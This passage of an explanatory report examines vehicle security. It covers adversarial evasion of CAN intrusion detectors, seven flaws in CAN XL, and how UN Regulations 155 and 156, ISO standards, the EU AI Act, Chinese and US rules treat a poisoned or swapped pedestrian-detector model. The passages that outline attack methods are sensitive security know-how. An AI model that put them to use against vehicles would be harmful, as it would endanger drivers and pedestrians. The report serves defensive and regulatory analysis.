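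In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the attacker made slight changes to messages and learned from the detector's answers, over many trials, which changes helped. This attack needed no substitute model and lowered the accuracy of detectors based on decision trees by about 70%. Training the detectors on the altered messages countered it effectively.

In the 2025 study, Barletta and colleagues examined whether a detector's design could slow this attack. They estimated how long it took to generate 92,270 adversarial messages. Adding trees slowed the attack on random forest and gradient boosting detectors but made little difference for XGBoost.

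A slower attack gives the manufacturer more time to respond only if someone notices the attempts. An attacker who buys the same detector in a scrapped ECU can prepare the messages at home, unnoticed. Larger detectors also take more computation in the car. An altered message still has to do what the attacker wants, such as turning the wheels, so a high evasion rate on recorded data does not prove that an attack would change how a car moves.

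The detection rates in the table are for attacks that did not adapt to the detector, so these results do not show how well INDRA, LATTE or TENET would resist an attack crafted to evade them. A carmaker should also test against attackers who know how the detector works.

### Seven flaws in CAN XL

Newer networks have much more room for authentication tags. CAN XL, the latest version of CAN, allows 2,048 bytes of data per message, so a full 16-byte tag takes up less than 1% of that space. According to CAN in Automation, the industry group for CAN, CAN XL can transmit up to 20 million bits per second, compared with 1 million for classic CAN.

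Serag and colleagues examined whether 14 kinds of attack on classic CAN would also work on newer networks:

| Network | Data per message | Attacks likely to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Classic CAN | 8 bytes | – |
| CAN FD | 64 bytes | 14 of 14 |
| CAN XL, error handling on | 2,048 bytes | 14 of 14 |
| CAN XL, error handling off | 2,048 bytes | 11 of 14 |
| 10BASE-T1S, a shared Ethernet cable | about 1,500 bytes | 10 of 14 |

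These are predictions from the standards, not test results. The attacks carry over mainly because the ECUs still share one wire. Serag and colleagues also imagined an ideal network with separate, encrypted channels and guaranteed time for each sender. Six of the 14 attacks would still work on it, because they exploit the ECUs' software or rely on false data from a compromised ECU.

Switching off error handling stops an attacker from forcing an ECU to disconnect itself, but it also removes a low-overhead way for the car to disconnect the attacker.

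CAN XL is due to have its own encryption and authentication, called CANsec. In *Beyond Ethernet* (2025), Wiemer, Mutter and colleagues propose basing it on MACsec, the existing standard for Ethernet. Serag and colleagues mathematically analysed a draft of CANsec and the version of MACsec for 10BASE-T1S. Both protect against outsiders, but neither stops a compromised ECU that holds the shared key from impersonating another. CANsec is still in development, so this could change.

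In September 2026, Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* reported seven previously unknown flaws in CAN XL. An attacker who controls one computer on the network could intercept and replace messages, take another computer offline, send different information to different systems or disrupt communication. CAN XL's basic rules for sending messages and handling errors also have all the known weaknesses of older CAN versions.

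The researchers confirmed the flaws in commercial CAN XL hardware and carried out attacks on a test set-up that imitates a car's network. Several attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on classic CAN. The results support some of Serag and colleagues' predictions, but the confirmation is not independent because the two teams overlap. The flaws do not help an attacker break into a car from outside, and the team did not test them on a production vehicle.

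Georgia Tech recommends message authentication, intrusion detection, and changes to the CAN XL standard that would prevent several of the attacks. Authentication tags would let receivers reject replaced messages unless the attacker has the key, but they would not keep a targeted ECU online. One company has fixed its device, but the seven flaws are in the standard, so every device that follows it has them. Few production cars use CAN XL yet, and changing the standard now would be much easier than replacing network chips in cars already on the road.

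## What vehicle regulations require

Suppose an intruder or a dishonest employee replaces the weights of a pedestrian detector just before the manufacturer signs an update. The signature is valid, so every car installs the altered model. In Europe and many other markets, UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 on software updates govern most of what the manufacturer must do about this threat. Both work through type approval, in which a government authority must approve a design before the manufacturer may sell cars built to it.

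Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

### Regulation 155 and the altered model

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, treat and monitor risks. The certificate lasts at most three years. Each vehicle type then needs its own approval. For this, the authority checks documents and tests a selection of the protections on a real vehicle. The Italian Type Approval Authority's *UN 155 Guidelines* (2022) likewise set out one procedure for auditing the company and another for testing the vehicle.

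The regulation does not mention AI, neural networks or training data, but its annex of threats includes one that matches the altered detector almost exactly. Item 12.3 covers software manipulated before the update process, "although the update process is intact". Other items cover staff who abuse their access, stolen signing keys, and supplied software engineered to enable an attack.

| When | What the manufacturer must do | Clause |
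|---|---|---|
| Before approval | identify and manage risks from suppliers | 7.3.2 |
| Before approval | assess every threat in the annex and any other relevant risk | 7.3.3 |
| Before approval | add proportionate protections | 7.3.4 |
| Before approval | test whether the protections work | 7.3.6 |
| While cars are in use | watch for attacks and keep data for investigating them | 7.2.2.2, 7.2.2.4, 7.3.7 |
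| While cars are in use | deal with threats that need a response in a "reasonable timeframe" | 7.2.2.3 |
| At least once a year | report new attacks and confirm that the protections still work | 7.4.1 |

The annex prescribes secure update procedures for item 12.3, even though this threat gets through a secure procedure. Clause 7.3.4 requires another appropriate measure when the prescribed one is not enough, but it leaves the choice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer could, for example, require both the training and testing teams to sign the weights.

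Poisoned training data is harder to find in the annex. It falls under "any other relevant risk", so a manufacturer that overlooks it has arguably broken the rule, but the authority would have to know enough to ask about it. The annex also covers adversarial inputs poorly. It mentions a magnet that misleads a gearbox sensor, and its remedy is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, but this does not stop a model from misreading a road sign with a sticker on it.

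The regulation requires the manufacturer to report to the authority yearly, "or more frequently if relevant". It sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting an attack, so the manufacturer has to judge how urgently to report an altered detector. The manufacturer must keep monitoring a vehicle type until no car of that type is in use. If its response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate, which can lead to its vehicles losing their approval.

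### Regulation 156 and the update

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) does not mention AI either, but it defines software as digital data and instructions, which covers a file of weights. The manufacturer again needs a certificate for its processes and an approval for each vehicle type. Several clauses apply to the altered detector:

- 7.1.1.2: identify every software version, with data for checking its integrity, such as a hash
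- 7.1.1.5 and 7.1.1.7: identify which other systems depend on the updated one, and confirm that the update suits each target car
- 7.1.1.8: assess whether the update affects any approved system
- 7.1.3.1: protect the update against manipulation before the update process begins
- 7.1.3.3: use appropriate methods to verify and validate the software
- 7.2.1.1: protect the update's authenticity and integrity

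Under the security clauses, the manufacturer must "reasonably prevent" manipulation. A hash helps reveal a file swapped between testing and signing if the testing team records it as soon as the tests end. If staff first compute the hash at signing, they record that of the altered file, and every later check passes.

Cars also carry software identification numbers that inspectors can read. UL's *Software update management systems according UNECE R156* gives the example of a number that begins with "RX79" because UN Regulation 79 covers steering. The manufacturer must change the number when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. A retrained detector that stays within the existing approval can keep the old number, so an inspector cannot rely on the number to tell the retrained detector from the old one.

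Draft UN guidance from 2023 recommends that AI updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. "Significantly" is hard to apply to a neural network. For example, the lane detector that Liao and colleagues poisoned lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images.

### Rating the risk with ISO/SAE 21434

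Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but doesn't prescribe a method. Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021 that covers vehicle electronics in general and has no separate method for AI. For the altered detector, the analysis would go as follows:

1. Engineers identify what needs protecting (the integrity of the weights) and the possible damage (the car does not brake for a pedestrian).
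2. They rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy. A possible death makes the safety impact "severe", the highest rating.
3. They work out the paths an attacker could take.
4. They rate how feasible each path is.
5. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
6. They decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

One of the standard's example methods for the fourth step adds up points for five factors, with more points for a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For a severe impact, an example matrix in the standard converts these ratings into risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2, respectively.

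The points below are illustrative. Another team of engineers could defend different ones.

| Factor | Outside intruder | Employee who can replace the file | Same employee, but a second team must also sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | up to a month: 4 | up to a week: 1 | up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | expert: 6 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | confidential: 7 | already has it: 0 | restricted: 3 |
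| Opportunity | moderate: 4 | easy: 1 | difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 23 |
| Feasibility | low | high | low |
| Risk value | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The risk rises from 3 to 5 when the engineers consider an employee instead of an outsider, and the second signature brings it back to 3. Engineers who considered only outsiders might therefore conclude that the second signature was unnecessary. Breier and Hou found a similar sensitivity for hardware attacks, where a published method made the same chip much easier to attack.

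The points measure the attacker's effort, not the probability that the car will miss a pedestrian, and they do not set a minimum robustness for the detector. Fleet size does not affect this safety rating, since one possible death is enough for "severe".

### ISO/PAS 8800 and faults without an attacker

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the first ISO document specifically about AI and safety in road vehicles. It extends two older safety standards: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but perform inadequately. Engineers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, manage its datasets throughout their life cycle, build a reasoned case that the component is safe, and keep checking it after release.

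It covers harm from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but not from deliberate attack, so a manufacturer still needs ISO/SAE 21434 for the altered detector. The two analyses partly overlap. A review for wrong labels may catch crude poisoning, and monitoring for missed pedestrians may reveal a swapped model.

### How the EU AI Act reaches cars

Article 15 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial inputs. This requirement does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's type-approval laws.

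Article 109 of the AI Act amends the EU's vehicle safety regulation. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI "into account" when it adopts detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. This obliges the Commission, not the carmaker, and it leaves room to adapt the requirements.

The European Union kept this arrangement when it amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July. Under the new Article 2(2), only three parts of the Act generally apply to high-risk AI in cars: the rule that classifies it as high-risk, a group of final provisions that includes Article 109, and a new Article 60a. Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of whether such systems meet the high-risk requirements. According to the preamble, corresponding requirements are expected to be added to vehicle law "in due course",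 with no date set. For machinery, the same regulation sets a deadline of 2 August 2028.

ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) gives that August 2028 date for vehicle safety components too. This conflicts with Article 2(2), which applies the duties to carmakers only once type-approval law includes them. Until then, a carmaker in the EU has no direct duty under Article 15 to protect its pedestrian detector against poisoning.

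### The UN regulation on automated driving

A UN forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, but they are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

UN News (2026) reports that the rules require an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, and evidence that test environments, including simulators, are credible. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. If the altered detector began to miss pedestrians, the required monitoring and reporting might reveal the problem, but only after the detector had reached the road. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the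 vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the cybersecurity provisions of the parallel global rules as consistent with Regulations 155 and 156.

### China's mandatory standards

China has its own binding standards. SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates* lists three that took effect at the start of 2026. Two more follow in 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) and USITO's notice on safety requirements for automated driving (2026).

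| Standard | Subject | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| GB 44495-2024 | vehicle cybersecurity | 1 January 2026 |
| GB 44496-2024 | software updates | 1 January 2026 |
| GB 44497-2024 | data storage for automated driving | 1 January 2026 |
| Driver-assistance standard | combined driver assistance | 1 January 2027 |
| GB 44721-2026 | automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 | 1 July 2027 |

Like Regulation 155, GB 44495 requires a management system. According to the table of contents from Code of China, it also contains technical requirements and test methods, whereas Regulation 155 leaves test methods to each authority. AI does not appear in any of GB 44495's chapter titles, so its tests may not cover how an AI model behaves.

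Chinese authorities also receive material that could help an investigation. DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) refers to carmakers reporting vulnerabilities and security incidents to the industry ministry and filing the source code of over-the-air updates with the market regulator. Investigators would learn little about the altered detector from source code, because the tampering is in the weights.

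### The US rule on suppliers

The United States does not use UN type approval. Its rule on connected vehicles, in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), bans hardware and software that directly enable a car's wireless connections, and software for automated driving, if they come from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations*.

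Manufacturers must file a declaration at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. They must certify that they have investigated their suppliers. They must also keep records of the author, date, component name and supplier of proprietary software additions. These records document the provenance of code, but not of the images used to train a neural network.

The rule would hardly affect the altered detector:

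- It concerns the supplier's ownership and control, so tampering by an employee of an American supplier does not breach it.
- A software update alone does not require a new declaration.
- It defines automated driving as performing the entire driving task, so a detector used only for driver assistance would probably fall outside it.
- It exempts components supplied before 17 March 2026, provided no company under Chinese or Russian control alters them later. An old model from a banned supplier could therefore stay in use, but that supplier could not retrain it.

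Open-source software is exempt if its human-readable source code is fully available. Weights are not human-readable, so it is unclear whether a public pre-trained network would qualify.

### Process rules or measurable resistance

UN regulators mostly regulate how manufacturers work. In March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the automated driving rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the parallel global rules set no single performance threshold.

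This approach makes sense because cars differ and attacks change faster than treaties. A list of tests written in 2020, when countries agreed on Regulation 155, could not have included the Rowhammer attack on separate graphics cards, which Lin and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. The duty to keep the risk assessment current covers that attack without an amendment.

The regulations' weakness is that they depend on authorities having some way to judge whether a manufacturer's protections are good enough. The proposal for a UN working group on AI, in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, acknowledges that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop safety-critical AI. Ranjbar and colleagues note that learned components come without formal guarantees, which makes them harder to certify.

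Under Regulation 155, each authority must upload its assessment methods and minimum performance levels to a secure UN database before granting its first approval, and other authorities can comment on them there. Minimum levels can therefore exist for each requirement, but they may differ between countries, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them.

Wallace Ruiz, in *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, proposes a limit that a laboratory could measure. Wallace Ruiz works for the testing company DEKRA and wants to certify AI components under SESIP, an existing security scheme for parts of connected devices. In symbols, the proposed requirement is

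*E*(*δ*) ≤ *ε* for every *δ* in Δ,

where *δ* is an adversarial change to the input, Δ the set of changes the test allows, *E* the model's prediction error and *ε* the highest error permitted. At SESIP level 2, testers would use random changes or public tools. Level 3 would add the best known attacks for the model's task, and levels 4 and 5 would require formal or semi-formal arguments.

The proposal does not set values for Δ and *ε*, which determine how strict the test is. The test would also miss a backdoor whose trigger lies outside Δ, such as a delivery rider in a yellow helmet when Δ contains only small pixel changes. It would catch the altered detector only if someone repeated it on the exact file that the cars receive. Wallace Ruiz lists retraining, model updates and the lack of a catalogue of AI attacks among the remaining gaps in certification.

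Little public evidence shows which approach protects cars better. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because it did not meet the cybersecurity requirements of Regulation 155. That suggests approval is a real hurdle, but not that approved cars resist attacks on their AI models. No authority appears to have published audit results on learned components, or to have ordered a recall or withdrawn an approval because one had been tampered with. The 2015 Jeep recall came before these rules.

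The UN may issue more specific guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI working group planned in July 2026 to discuss when to submit a formal reference document, with the UN forum's June 2027 session as the target.
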